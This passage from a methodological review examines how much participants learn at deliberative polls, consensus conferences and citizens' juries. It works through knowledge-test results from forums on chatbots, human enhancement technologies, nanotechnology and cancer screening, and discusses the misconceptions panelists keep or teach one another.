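Chang and colleagues also found that gains on items with a single right answer came with a fall in "don't know" answers. They infer that panelists were learning new facts, not giving up false beliefs. A greater willingness to guess could produce the same pattern, but guessing alone can't explain the largest gain. In Germany, 60.5 percent of panelists did not answer the hallucination item correctly at first. If the item had four options and all of these panelists had later guessed at random, the score would have risen by about 15 points. It rose by 20.5, so at least some German panelists must have learned what the word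 means.

A control group of 1,108 people took both surveys without deliberating. Chang and colleagues use this group to study changes of opinion but do not report its knowledge scores. Those scores would have been valuable because chatbots were constantly in the news, and people could have learned about them without deliberating. The share of panelists who had used ChatGPT or a similar program rose by 7 to 12 points between the surveys. Some may have learned about chatbots by trying one, whether or not the forum prompted them to.

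In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on AI policy in which panelists discussed proposals from a Colorado law. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in healthcare, housing and the workplace, but not chatbots. The lab's summary gives group sizes but no knowledge scores. Scores from the Meta forum can't replace them because the two events called for different technical knowledge. A person may know what a hallucination is but not how a landlord's software ranks applicants or what counts as evidence that it treats them unfairly.

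### Comparing the gains

The table gives averages over all the items each group of researchers kept. The figures for Denmark and the Meta forum come from averaging the published item scores.

| Poll | Year | Panelists | Length | Items | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Change in control group (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, Britain | 1994 | 301 | 11 hours | 7 | 52 | 62 | | 0.20 |
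| The euro, Denmark | 2000 | 364 | Weekend | 7 | 61 | 83 | +6 | 0.57 |
| EU policy, EU-wide | 2007 | 362 | 3 days | 9 | | | | |
| Unemployment, Kaposvár | 2008 | 108 | 2 days | 9 | 30 | 37 | | 0.10 |
| Chatbots, Brazil | 2023 | 336 | 2 days | 5 | 30 | 34 | | 0.05 |
| Chatbots, Germany | 2023 | 402 | 2 days | 5 | 36 | 48 | | 0.18 |
| Chatbots, Spain | 2023 | 414 | 2 days | 5 | 35 | 45 | | 0.15 |
| Chatbots, United States | 2023 | 393 | 2 days | 5 | 41 | 50 | | 0.16 |
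| AI policy, United States and Colorado | 2025 | 202 and 52 | | | | | | |

Luskin and Fishkin write in *Deliberation and Learning* that evidence from a long series of deliberative polls suggests that many participants learn a lot. The Danish poll fits that description, but in every other poll with average scores before and after, the normalised gain was 0.20 or less. The average Danish panelist answered about one and a half more questions correctly at the end than at recruitment, while the average panelist elsewhere answered less than one more correctly.

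Denmark's lead could have causes other than better teaching at its weekend. Danes were about to vote on the question the panel was discussing, and the whole public was learning from the campaign. Five of the seven Danish items also needed only a yes or no, while the Hungarian items required exact figures and obscure place names. Counting only the legal items would raise the British normalised gain from 0.20 to 0.39, so the choice of questions can affect the result as much as anything that happens at the event.

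### What the items test

Most of these items test recall. Panelists had to recognise that Britain had the most prisoners in Western Europe, that euro coins would have a national side or that a certain town was the right answer. The Meta forum also tested concepts, such as what a hallucination is and how a chatbot works.

Questions about magnitude are uncommon. Of the items quoted here, only the five in Kaposvár tested whether panelists knew the size of something they were there to discuss, and those are the ones on which panelists made no measurable progress. The Meta forum's item on hallucinations tested only a concept. A panelist could answer it correctly without knowing whether a chatbot makes things up in one answer out of ten or one out of a thousand, a difference that matters when deciding whether chatbots should answer medical questions.

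The Danish test came closest to covering consequences. Panelists had to say whether Denmark could still set its own interest rates if it adopted the euro, and the answer follows directly from the rules of membership. A fuller test would also have required them to say what would happen if unemployment rose in Denmark but not in the rest of the euro area, when Denmark could no longer cut rates to encourage borrowing and hiring. None of the items quoted here required panelists to reason through that many steps or to choose between two conflicting studies.

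The lack of such items may hide learning as well as ignorance. After watching the British discussions, Luskin and colleagues thought many panelists had absorbed the point that prison is very expensive and may not work. The panelists had also heard how hard it is to stop a determined thief. But no knowledge item covered the cost of a prison place or the effect of security measures on burglary, so the scores can't show whether panelists had understood these points or merely heard them.

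### Do short tests reflect wider learning?

Luskin and colleagues defend short tests by arguing that the items are only a sample, and an easy one, of what panelists learn. They suggest that someone who answers all seven items correctly may know only 10 percent, or even 1 percent, of what there is to know about the subject. The test's ceiling also hides what high scorers go on to learn. They also expect people who already know a lot to learn the most, since new information is easier to absorb when it connects with something familiar.

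For example, suppose Anna gets six of seven items right before the event and seven afterwards, while Ben goes from two to five. Anna has gained one point on this short test and Ben three. Suppose also that a thorough examination of 100 questions would have shown Anna going from 30 to 60 and Ben from 5 to 15. Anna has then learned three times as much as Ben. Their final scores on the short test, seven and five, put them in the right order, but their gains do not. For this reason, Luskin and colleagues use the final score instead of the gain when they examine whether learning led to changes of opinion. In computer simulations, *Measuring Learning in Informative Processes* also found that true gains were only weakly correlated with observed gains but strongly correlated with final scores.

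This is a good argument for using final scores to identify who learned the most, but it is much less helpful for finding out how much the panel as a whole learned, or about what. Anna would still finish with a higher score than Ben if neither had learned a single number. The Kaposvár results suggest this can happen, since panelists improved on the items with answers in words but not on the percentages. In Manchester, panelists' scores improved on prisons but not on general politics, at least by the end of the weekend. Panelists interviewed ten months later did show gains in political knowledge, so some effects of taking part may appear too late for a test on the last day.

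Other evidence suggests that panelists learn things that factual questions don't measure. Smets and Isernia found that deliberation made participants' beliefs about technical issues, such as the EU and climate change, more complex. On more emotive issues, such as immigration, it strengthened the beliefs they already held. More complex beliefs are not always more accurate. A panelist may come to link unemployment with wages, training and migration, but misunderstand each link.

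Organisers could test the defence by writing a much larger set of questions before the event, for example 100 items divided equally among facts, concepts, numbers, consequences and conflicting evidence. In a poll of 300 people, each panelist could answer ten randomly drawn items before deliberating and another ten afterwards, and a control group that did not deliberate could do the same over the same period. Each item would then get about 30 answers per round. That is too few to judge a single question, but the 20 items on numbers would get about 600 answers per round, enough to estimate the panel's average on numbers to within roughly 4 points.

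All panelists would also take a short test like those in the table. If their scores on numbers and consequences rose about as much as their short-test scores, and by more than the control group's, organisers could reasonably treat the easy items as a sample of wider learning. If scores on numbers stayed flat while short-test scores rose by 10 points, as the Kaposvár results suggest they would, the short test would be measuring mainly the kinds of knowledge it covers. The larger set of questions would also show whether people who begin with high scores really do learn the most, because it would include questions hard enough for them to get wrong at the start.

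## How much consensus conferences and other technology panels learn

Consensus conferences take much more of panelists' time than weekend polls do, so panelists have more opportunity to learn, but organisers have seldom tested whether they do. *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston 1998) found few formal evaluations of any kind, and those mostly studied how organisers set up and ran the conferences. The most useful test results come from a 2008 American forum on technologies that might enhance human abilities.

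### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The National Citizens' Technology Forum (NCTF) adapted the Danish consensus conference to a much larger country by running six panels at once and linking them online. The panels met in March 2008 in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*). The panelists considered how nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) might improve people's bodies and minds. Nanotechnology is engineering with structures measured in billionths of a metre.

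Before the first meeting, panelists received a 61-page briefing document. Researchers at Arizona State University drafted it, and a two-member committee, with one member from the Danish Board of Technology, reviewed it for accuracy, balance and readability. It included fictional scenes set in the future, such as one about a brain chip that loads information while its owner sleeps. Scientists had checked that the scenes were technically plausible.

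Each panel met in person for a weekend. Panelists from all six sites then joined nine two-hour online sessions and questioned experts in some of them. The five experts included a specialist in brain implants, a specialist in the regulation of medical technology and a philosopher of science. Each panel wrote its own report at a second weekend. *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* (Powell, Colin and colleagues, 2010) puts the total commitment at more than 40 hours, nearly four times as long as the Manchester poll. But most of the participants studied in *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) found the online sessions chaotic and felt that some of their key questions had gone unanswered.

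*Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb 2011) gives the scores of 71 panelists who answered the same six multiple-choice questions before and after the forum. They averaged 3.97 correct answers before and 5.27 after, or 66 and 88 percent. The normalised gain is 0.64, higher than in any of the deliberative polls with comparable scores, including Denmark's.

### Adding confidence to the score

After each question, panelists also said how confident they were in their answer or admitted that they had guessed. Cobb used this to calculate a second score:

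| Answer | Panelist's confidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Very confident | 2 |
| Correct | Less confident, but not guessing | 1 |
| Correct | Guessing | 0 |
| Wrong | Guessing | 0 |
| Wrong | Confident | −1 |

A panelist who is confidently wrong on all six questions scores −6, and one who is right and very confident on all six scores 12.

Suppose a panelist answers four of six questions correctly before the forum. She is very confident of two of those answers, fairly confident of the third and guessing on the fourth. Of her two wrong answers, she is confident of one and guessing on the other. Her confidence-weighted score is 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 + 0, or 4. After the forum she answers five correctly, is very confident of four of them and fairly confident of the fifth, and guesses wrongly on the last question, which gives her 9 points. Her scores are close to the real averages, which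 rose from 3.72 to 8.96.

This score more than doubled, which Cobb takes as a sign that panelists learned more deeply than the simple count suggests. But the doubling depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the same scale ran from 0 to 18, the average would have risen by about half, from 9.72 to 14.96. Panelists achieved about the same share of the possible improvement on both measures, 64 percent on the simple count and 63 percent on this score.

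The second score also shows that panelists had become surer of their answers. To average 8.96 points from 5.27 correct answers, they must have been very confident of at least 70 percent of those answers. Some of the 5.24-point rise probably reflects confidence alone. Panelists averaged 1.3 more correct answers, which would account for only 3.9 points even if each had replaced a confident error, a change worth 3 points. Reporting correct answers and confidence separately would be clearer, because someone who already knows all six answers can gain 6 points just by becoming surer of them.

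Hamlett and colleagues report that the share of panelists who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 percent. It is reasonable for people to become less confident about how a technology will turn out as they become more confident about what it is.

### What six questions can show

Powell and colleagues give the percentage of correct answers on four of the six questions, with the panel in Madison, Wisconsin, shown separately:

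| Question | Other five sites, before (%) | Other five sites, after (%) | Madison, before (%) | Madison, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What nanotechnology refers to | 72 | 91 | 87 | 100 |
| What nanoscience is | 57 | 76 | 67 | 93 |
| What a transhumanist is | 56 | 85 | 60 | 86 |
| What NBIC is | 61 | 93 | 67 | 100 |

A transhumanist is someone who favours using technology to overcome human limits. The percentages are based on 86 people before the forum and 68 after it, so part of the change may be due to who left.

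Four of the six questions were about the meaning of a term. The other two were about technologies that might connect brains to computers and what was likely to happen in the near future. Both bear on how soon enhancement might arrive, which is more useful for a panel to know than a definition. But none of the questions covered the size of a risk or the cost of an implant, or required panelists to follow a chain of consequences or compare conflicting studies. Hamlett and colleagues conclude that ordinary people can learn "the important details of even very complex issues", but six questions of this kind are not enough to support that claim.

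The test may also have missed some of what panelists learned, because it did not cover nanotechnology's effects on the environment. Three of the six panels raised environmental concerns in their reports. One Madison panelist told interviewers that environmental waste from nanotechnology "had never occurred to me before" and worried that people would inhale particles too small to see.

The questions also seem to have been fairly easy. Before the forum, 58 percent of panelists said they had heard nothing or just a little about nanotechnology, yet the panel answered two-thirds of the questions correctly. Perhaps the wrong options were easy to rule out. By the end, panelists missed less than one question on average, so many were at or near the maximum score.

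### Who took the tests

The NCTF had no control group, and its organisers did not choose panelists at random. Cobb acknowledges that looking forward to the forum, or talking to people outside it, may have affected the results. News coverage probably explains little of the gain, since the research he cites found that public knowledge of nanotechnology had risen very little over several years. A greater concern is that panelists could have looked up the answers, because they took both tests online. But some may have read the briefing document before the first test, which would make the forum's effect look smaller than it was.

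The panelists knew more about technology than most Americans. Almost a third had attended graduate school, compared with 9 percent of the population. The organisers meant to exclude people with business connections to the technologies, but Powell and colleagues found that 14 of those selected said they worked for a business involved in NBIC. One panelist considered herself a transhumanist and was presumably already familiar with the idea. In Madison, three of the 15 panelists worked in related fields, and another had written a substantial newspaper story on the risks of nanotechnology.

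Dropout probably did not inflate the scores. Of the 89 people who took the first test, four never attended and 12 did not complete the second test. The dropouts were disproportionately wealthy and highly educated, so those who remained were somewhat more representative of the public. Cobb also compared the scores of the same 71 people before and after.

### Knowledge and changes of opinion

Many panelists changed their minds about particular enhancements. Opposition to implants that send information from one brain to another rose from 30 to 51 percent, and opposition to bionic eyes with extreme zoom rose from 14 to 36 percent. Support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89 percent. Yet Cobb found that neither knowledge score explained panelists' opinions or how those opinions changed.

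He thinks the most likely reason is that the facts tested had no logical connection with the opinions. This is plausible, because knowing the definition of nanoscience gives nobody a reason to accept or reject a bionic eye. A connection was also harder to find because most panelists had five or six correct answers by the end, so their knowledge varied little. Questions on how often implants fail, or whether surgeons can safely remove them, would have been more likely to reveal a link.

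### An evening at the museum

Three American science museums held much shorter events on nanotechnology in health care in spring 2008. Attendees listened to two speakers for about an hour, asked questions and then spent about 45 minutes in small groups discussing sunscreens that contain nanoparticles and medical uses of the technology. In surveys before and after the event, Flagg and Knight-Williams (2008), in *Summative Evaluation of NISE Network’s Public Forum*, asked attendees to define nanotechnology in their own words. This is harder than choosing a definition from a list, as NCTF panelists did. Of the 45 attendees, 32 completed both surveys. The researchers coded the definitions in random order.

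| What the definition included | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A scale too small for an ordinary microscope | 34 | 69 |
| A scale that is microscopic or larger | 56 | 28 |
| Materials behave differently at this scale | 9 | 34 |
| No answer or "don't know" | 9 | 3 |

Half of the 32 participants worked in science or medicine. In a single evening, the number who gave the right scale rose from nine to eleven in that group and from two to eleven among the other 16, so the second group caught up with the first.

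Far fewer attendees mentioned that materials behave differently at the nanoscale, even though the organisers' manual suggested that speakers explain this. The omission is important because this difference is the main reason a familiar substance can pose a new risk as a nanoparticle. Some attendees may have known about it but not thought to include it in a definition.

The museums also asked attendees to rate their agreement with the statement "I feel informed about nanotechnology" on a seven-point scale, and the average rose from 3.8 to 5.3. Tested and self-reported knowledge both rose here, although many attendees who felt better informed still left the point about properties out of their definitions. There was no control group. Attendees completed the second survey straight after the event, so their definitions show only what they could recall that evening.

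### Panels with less direct evidence

Evidence of learning on other technology panels comes mostly from interviews, organisers' impressions or the quality of a report. The first American consensus conference, held near Boston in April 1997, considered telecommunications and the future of democracy. Its 15 panelists spent two weekends preparing, including instruction in telecommunications policy and in using the internet. They then heard 16 experts and wrote a four-page statement. Guston evaluated the panel by interviewing nearly everyone involved by telephone, including panelists, experts, staff and policymakers.

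In interviews, panelists report their own learning, while experts' opinions of the panelists are inferences from the panel's questions and statement. Interviews can uncover learning that a short test would miss. But interviews held afterwards can't establish what panelists knew at the start, because people's memory of what they didn't know is imperfect.

According to the Co-Intelligence Institute, Richard Sclove, one of the organisers, made the bolder claim that the panelists ended up knowing more about telecommunications than the average member of Congress who votes on it. This may well be true, since few members of Congress can spend seven days on the subject, but someone would have had to give both groups the same test to establish it.

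The panel also did not question the experts together, which is one of the best opportunities to learn how to weigh evidence. Panelists in a Danish conference do this, and can ask one expert to respond to another. Sclove, in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, calls leaving this out "an unfortunate omission". Guston explains that many experts could not stay for the whole event, largely because the organisers could not afford to pay them. Without joint questioning, the panelists had less help deciding whom to believe when experts disagreed.

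Accounts of the 1994 British conference on plant biotechnology also rely on inference. Times Higher Education reported that the head of the research council that co-organised the conference congratulated the panel on its findings. He could judge whether the findings were sensible, but he could not determine from them how much each of the 16 panelists understood.

*Effects of participation* (Mayer, de Vries and Geurts, 1996) reports a more systematic study, a quasi-experimental evaluation of how taking part in a Dutch conference on human genetics research affected people. "Quasi-experimental" means that researchers look for the effects of an event without assigning people to it at random. Such a study can include a knowledge test but doesn't have to. Cobb cites Einsiedel and Eastlick's study of a Canadian conference on food biotechnology among works that recommend small-group deliberation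 as a way to form informed opinions, but not as evidence of a measured gain in knowledge. He adds that researchers who study science and technology panels have very rarely measured the effects of deliberation.

Claims about what AI panels learn can be just as indirect. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI* reports that members of the 2023 People's Panel on AI tried ChatGPT. They found that its information stopped at a certain date and that it could not answer questions about the day's weather. According to the article, this gave them a clearer idea of what generative AI is.

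This is also an inference, although the exercise was well chosen. One panelist might have learned only that ChatGPT can't report the weather, which stopped being true once chatbots could search the web. Another might have understood that a model learns from a fixed collection of data, and so could work out why web access would remove the problem. The organisers could have told them apart by asking what would have to change for the chatbot to answer correctly.

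### What a panel's report shows

Organisers often cite a panel's report as proof that its members understood the subject. Cobb says that the six NCTF reports provide solid evidence of thoughtful learning, but he did not have experts check their factual claims. Praise from an official, such as the panel in Britain received, does not establish that a report is accurate either.

A correct report is stronger evidence that panelists understood the material if they wrote it without help. The British panel wrote its eight-page summary "without outside intervention", according to Times Higher Education. Danish reports are weaker evidence because experts point out technical errors before publication, so only the earlier drafts would show what the panelists got wrong.

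Even an uncorrected report can contain knowledge that most of its authors lack, especially when a panel has a few well-informed members, as Madison's did. At the museums, where everyone had heard from experts, only about a third of attendees mentioned in their own definitions that materials behave differently at very small scales. A joint report by the same people could still have included the point.

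Experts can shape a report before anyone drafts it, because they largely determine what panelists hear. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) examines how expert authority works in practice at a Danish conference on environmental economics. The NCTF drew all five of its online experts from universities. If such a group shared a mistaken assumption, panelists could learn it as fact, and reviewers from the same background might mark it as correct.

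Many recommendations also make few factual claims. All six NCTF panels wanted effective regulation and better public information, and five wanted fair access to enhancements. A person could endorse all of this without knowing what nanotechnology is. Some panels proposed a new regulatory agency, while others preferred to strengthen the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A report that explained this choice would reveal more about what the panelists understood, because they would need to know the extent of the FDA's existing powers.

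About 90 percent of panelists in the National Citizens' Technology Forum said their group's report accurately reflected their preferences. This shows that they supported the report, but not that they understood its technical content. Researchers who want to use a report as evidence of understanding should keep the draft from before any expert corrections and have independent specialists check each factual claim in it for accuracy. They should then ask panelists individually, without the report in front of them, to explain a few technical passages and say what would follow if those passages were wrong.

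## Which figures and facts panelists still get wrong

Panelists often learn that a risk exists without learning how large it is. A Danish deliberative poll on breast cancer screening shows this clearly because its organisers tested both conceptual and numerical knowledge and published the scores for each item. The scores don't show why panelists answered incorrectly, but transcripts from British juries on cancer screening suggest possible reasons.

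### The Danish screening poll

Denmark offers women aged 50 to 69 a free mammogram (a breast X-ray) every two years. It can find a cancer early enough to save a woman's life. It can also cause a false alarm or lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have made her ill. Doctors can't yet tell which cancers are harmless, so they treat them all, and women with harmless ones suffer the effects of treatment for no benefit.

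In September 2020, 89 people aged 18 to 70 met online for a day to consider the breast cancer screening programme. Jensen, Hansen and colleagues report in *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* (2021) that the panel closely resembled the Danish population in age, education and initial opinion of screening. Everyone received a 20-minute video and a fact sheet. To make the numbers easier to learn, the researchers rounded them, expressed them as counts of women and illustrated them with icon arrays.

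The panelists deliberated for five hours, in groups of eight and in full sessions where they questioned a doctor, an anthropologist and a health economist. They answered the same 13 knowledge questions at recruitment, after the opening video, at the end of the day and a month later.

Jensen and colleagues classed a panelist's knowledge as high if they answered at least nine items correctly, which was more than two-thirds of the total. The share with high knowledge rose from 1 percent at recruitment to 56 percent after the video. Deliberation added no statistically significant gain. A month later, panelists had kept most, but not all, of what they had learned. Because panelists watched the video first, they had more left to learn from it than from deliberation, so trials that separate reading from discussion better show what each contributes.

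A panelist could also reach the threshold for high knowledge without knowing any numbers, because nine of the 13 items were conceptual.

### Concepts and numbers

The table gives the results for the 84 panelists who at recruitment had an opinion on what Denmark should do with the programme. It leaves out the five who were undecided.

| Knowledge item | Kind | Correct at recruitment (%) | Correct after deliberation (%) |
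|---|---|---|---|
| Screening is for women without symptoms | Concept | 68 | 81 |
| Not all breast cancers cause illness | Concept | 55 | 93 |
| Screening reduces breast cancer deaths | Concept | 95 | 90 |
| Screening increases breast cancer diagnoses | Concept | 70 | 90 |
| Screening leads to some unnecessary treatment | Concept | 15 | 91 |
| What a false positive result means | Concept | 40 | 62 |
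| Screening will not find every breast cancer | Concept | 59 | 91 |
| Screening may mean more years as a patient | Concept | 22 | 86 |
| The benefit to measure is reduced mortality | Concept | 52 | 73 |
| Deaths from breast cancer without screening | Number | 13 | 21 |
| Deaths from breast cancer with screening | Number | 15 | 30 |
| Number of women overdiagnosed | Number | 9 | 21 |
| Number of women with false alarms | Number | 7 | 34 |

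On average, correct answers rose from 53 to 84 percent on the conceptual items and from 11 to 27 percent on the numerical ones, which are normalised gains of 0.66 and 0.17. The conceptual gain is higher than in any of the deliberative polls compared earlier, and the numerical gain is about the same as the gains in the Meta forum.

After deliberation, 91 percent of panelists knew that screening leads some women to have unnecessary treatment, but only 21 percent could say how many women it overdiagnoses. Most panelists therefore knew about a serious harm but not how common it is, so they had little basis for deciding whether the lives saved were worth it.

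At most 21 percent of these panelists knew all four numbers, because only 21 percent knew the least-known one. The share could be as low as zero, depending on whether the same people answered each item correctly. The average panelist knew about one of the four. Jensen and colleagues report that 21 to 33 percent of everyone who took the test answered each numerical item correctly, so the same maximum applies to the whole panel.

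Panelists had to write these numbers down, so lucky guesses probably added little to the scores. But some wrong answers may have been close. A panelist who wrote 15 when the highest accepted answer was 14 knew far more than one who wrote 300, but neither got a mark. Publishing the spread of answers would show how many panelists had the right order of magnitude, which may be enough for some decisions.

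After deliberation, 38 percent of panelists still did not choose the right meaning of a false positive result. The question's wording may partly explain this. One option described a mammogram that "looks abnormal" before further tests find no cancer, and another described one that "shows breast cancer" before further tests find none. A panelist who understood false alarms could still choose the wrong one.

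A more serious problem is that 27 percent did not choose reduced mortality when asked how to measure the benefit of screening. The other options were the number of women diagnosed and how long women live with a diagnosis. Overdiagnosis increases the number diagnosed, and earlier detection can increase the time a woman lives with a diagnosis even if she dies on the same day she would have otherwise. A panelist who used either measure would count some of the harm of screening as a benefit.

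The share of panelists who knew that screening reduces deaths fell by five percentage points, or about four people. Perhaps hearing so much about the harms made them doubt the benefit, but a change this small could also be due to chance.

The study had no control group, and panelists may have done better simply because they had seen the questions before. Jensen and colleagues think the gains are too large for this to explain most of them. That seems right for an item that rose from 15 to 91 percent, but less certain for one that rose from 13 to 21 percent.

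### What counted as a correct number

The four numerical items asked panelists to imagine 1,000 women followed from age 50 to 69. The researchers accepted any answer from 8 to 14 for breast cancer deaths without screening and, according to the table in their paper, the same range for deaths with screening. *Mammography screening* (Jensen, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the same poll, also lists this range.

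The repetition could be a misprint. It could also be deliberate, because if screening prevents only one or two deaths per 1,000 women, both true figures could fall within the range. But if the researchers did mark the answers this way, the two items can't show whether panelists knew how much good screening does. Consider three panelists who would all get full marks:

| Deaths without screening | Deaths with screening | What the panelist believes |
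|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | Screening saves six lives |
| 11 | 11 | Screening saves nobody |
| 9 | 13 | Screening costs four lives |

No other item covered the number of deaths prevented, although this is probably the most important figure for the decision. A convenor could ask for it directly, with a range narrow enough to exclude zero.

The accepted range for overdiagnosis was also 8 to 14, so someone who remembered only "about ten" could have answered three of the four numerical items correctly. The range for false alarms was 100 to 200. Scores were low even with these wide ranges, and the 21 to 34 percent who got each item right may not have known the precise figures.

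### Mistaken beliefs in British juries

Panelists can look up a forgotten number on a fact sheet, but a persistent misconception is harder to correct because they don't know they have it. Several examples come from British juries on risk-stratified cancer screening, which uses personal risk to decide whom to screen and how often.

For *A community jury study exploring the public acceptability of using risk stratification*, Dennison, Boscott and colleagues (2022) ran three online juries with 29 people in all. On the first morning, the panelists watched four expert presentations and questioned the speakers. On the second morning, they deliberated with a facilitator and then without one before giving a verdict. Two juries unanimously accepted the principle of using risk, and six of the ten members of the third supported some form of it.

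The researchers found evidence that panelists understood many complicated ideas but based some decisions on misunderstandings. Many seemed to believe that a few powerful genes account for all inherited risk. Some did not accept that body mass index helps to predict cancer, even after discussing it with experts. Panelists had seen figures on the size of the benefit, but it didn't seem to matter much to them, and they favoured the approach if it brought any benefit at all.

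Taylor, Dennison and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of risk stratification within bowel cancer screening*, found similar problems in four more juries, with 31 people. Some panelists confused having a risk assessment with being screened, or family history with genetics. In one jury, some thought certain behaviour would automatically qualify people for screening or exclude them, when it would be only one part of the assessment.

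Other panelists worried that people with blood in their stool sample would be refused a colonoscopy, an internal examination of the bowel, because their other risk factors were low. Taylor and colleagues describe this as a confusion that persisted after discussion with the experts. But the worry was partly justified. The English programme already refers people only if the amount of blood exceeds a threshold, and raising it for low-risk people would exclude some who would otherwise be referred. The panelists' mistake was assuming that any trace of blood counts as a positive result. One panelist said that two people with the same amount of blood deserved the same place in the queue, which is a view about fairness rather than a factual error.

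Neither group of researchers tested panelists' knowledge, so they can't say how many people held each false belief or whether the juries made it more or less common. The transcripts do show how the beliefs entered the discussion, which helps identify their causes.

### Theories panelists bring with them

The belief in a few all-important genes probably came from outside the juries, since Dennison and colleagues describe it as a preconceived idea. One panelist argued that a genetic test would give certainty because someone either had "this BRCA gene" or didn't, and added "don't ask me what it is". Certain faults in the BRCA genes greatly raise the risk of some cancers, but many other genes each change a person's risk slightly, so a test usually gives a probability rather than a yes or no.

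A panelist who expects certainty from genetic tests will give them too much weight. In one jury, seven of the ten members raised their hands when asked whether genetics and family history should be the prime factor. That preference isn't necessarily wrong, since a rare gene can identify a few people at very high risk. But Dennison and colleagues cite estimates that modifiable risks such as smoking account for 38 percent of cancers and inherited ones for at most 10 percent. Taylor and colleagues say that genetic models currently have limited power to predict who will develop bowel cancer.

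A convenor can look for mistaken theories before the briefing by asking panelists to predict something. For example, the convenor could ask, "If a woman has no fault in her BRCA genes, could she still have inherited a higher risk of breast cancer?" Someone who thinks a single gene is responsible will say no and can usually explain why. Asking what BRCA stands for would not reveal that belief.

The Danish poll offers some evidence that direct correction works. Its video opened by correcting common misunderstandings, including the belief that every cancer eventually causes symptoms. The share of panelists who knew that not all breast cancers cause illness then rose from 55 to 93 percent. The researchers did not test a version of the video without the corrections, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from them. Still, stating a false belief and explaining why it is wrong seems more likely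 to work than presenting only the facts and leaving panelists to notice the conflict.

Explaining a method can also increase panelists' confidence in it without correcting their false beliefs about it. Two members of the first British jury said hearing about genetics had made them more willing to accept genetic scores, but this does not show that they knew how the scores work.

### Distrust of the data

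Some panelists understood what an expert had said but didn't believe it. A British panelist objected that an athlete could have a BMI of 40, and another agreed that the measure was "pretty flawed". They were right about athletes, because BMI doesn't distinguish muscle from fat. But that doesn't make BMI useless for predicting cancer across a whole population, because few people are that muscular.

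An ordinary knowledge question can't distinguish disbelief from ignorance, because panelists who reject the right answer and panelists who never heard it will both get it wrong. To tell them apart, researchers can ask panelists what the expert said about weight and cancer, and then whether they think the expert was right. Panelists who know what the expert said but disagree need a response to their objection rather than a repeat of the presentation.

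Convenors can also ask whether the briefing material seemed biased, and in which direction. In the Danish poll, 29 percent of panelists felt that the video had pushed their opinion in a certain direction, but the researchers didn't ask which one. The direction matters because someone who thinks a video exaggerates the harms may discount its figure for overdiagnosis but trust its figure for lives saved.

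The British transcripts suggest that expert discussion persuades some doubters but not others. One panelist cited what the doctors had said about weight as a reason to include it. A more specific reply might have helped those who remained unconvinced, such as showing whether the link between BMI and cancer remains when very athletic people are left out of the data, but neither British study tried this. Distrust can also be justified, so the reply should address the panelist's objection and leave them free to reject the answer.

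### Errors that panelists teach one another

In the British juries on risk and screening, neutral facilitators did not offer their own interpretations, and they contacted an expert when a new question arose. This arrangement could easily miss a false statement made confidently, because the speaker wasn't asking a question. For the final deliberation, the researchers switched off their cameras and microphones, and panelists could reach them only by text. The spokesperson presented the verdict immediately afterward, which left little opportunity to correct anything said in private.

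Two members of the third jury argued that family history was a poor guide to present-day risk, one with a facilitator present and one without. In the facilitated discussion, the first called it "a complete waste of time" because earlier generations had faced more pollution and stress. In the private session, the second said that coal smog had been the main cause of cancer at all ages in the 1960s and 1970s, so family history was not accurate for today. The second member may have held this view already, but hearing it from someone else could have made it seem more credible. In the end, one of the ten members wanted a risk score that left out both family history and BMI.

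A convenor can detect errors that spread this way by comparing small groups within a panel. If members of one group give the same wrong answer after deliberation, and no one on the panel gave it beforehand, it probably came from that group's discussion. Someone can also listen to the recordings during a break and list the factual claims that need checking. In the British juries, this would have been possible only if the private session had ended well before the verdict.

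Discussion can also correct errors. Taylor and colleagues note that panelists helped one another understand the material. In the Danish poll, each round of group discussion led to a full session with the experts, where panelists could check what they had heard. The share of panelists with high knowledge did not change significantly during the deliberation, so if errors did spread, they did not noticeably lower the overall result. Because every group had the expert sessions, the poll can't show whether those sessions prevented errors from spreading. Even so, a short technical check before the vote, like the one Danish consensus conferences hold before publishing a report, would take little effort.

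### Beliefs that protect an opinion

Motivated reasoning means accepting or rejecting evidence based on whether it supports what one wants to believe. Most of the Danish panelists held an opinion that could bias them this way. When recruited, 72 percent strongly supported continuing the screening programme. That share fell to 55 percent after the video, rose to 65 percent after deliberation and was 58 percent a month later.

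Jensen and colleagues looked for selective learning by comparing panelists who at first wanted to continue the programme with those who wanted to expand it, and found no significant difference. This test is weak because both groups supported screening, and only two panelists wanted to end the programme. There is better evidence against selective learning among those who wanted to expand the programme. The share of them who knew about unnecessary treatment rose from 14 to 89 percent, even though this fact counted against their position.

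Learning the fact did not necessarily change panelists' verdicts. In the later paper, Jensen and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.03 between how much panelists learned and how far they changed their recommendations. The facts may still have had some influence. Most panelists learned the same few concepts, and if those concepts made everyone slightly more sceptical, the correlation would not reflect that shift.

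The researchers also asked panelists how many deaths screening would have to prevent, out of 1,000 women, for the programme to be acceptable to them. The share who said one was enough rose from 25 percent at recruitment to 42 percent after deliberation. Some may have lowered their standard so they could keep supporting the programme. Others may not have known at first what number was realistic, and chosen a more sensible standard once they did.

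Only 40 percent of panelists ended up with a recommendation that matched their stated standards for deaths prevented and overdiagnosis, up from 21 percent. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the other 60 percent went against their own preferences, but their definition of a match makes that number too high. They counted a recommendation to continue as a match only if the panelist accepted a small benefit and at least 20 overdiagnoses, and a recommendation to stop only if the panelist demanded a large benefit and accepted no more than five. A panelist who would accept a small benefit but no more than five overdiagnoses therefore counted as a mismatch whatever they recommended.

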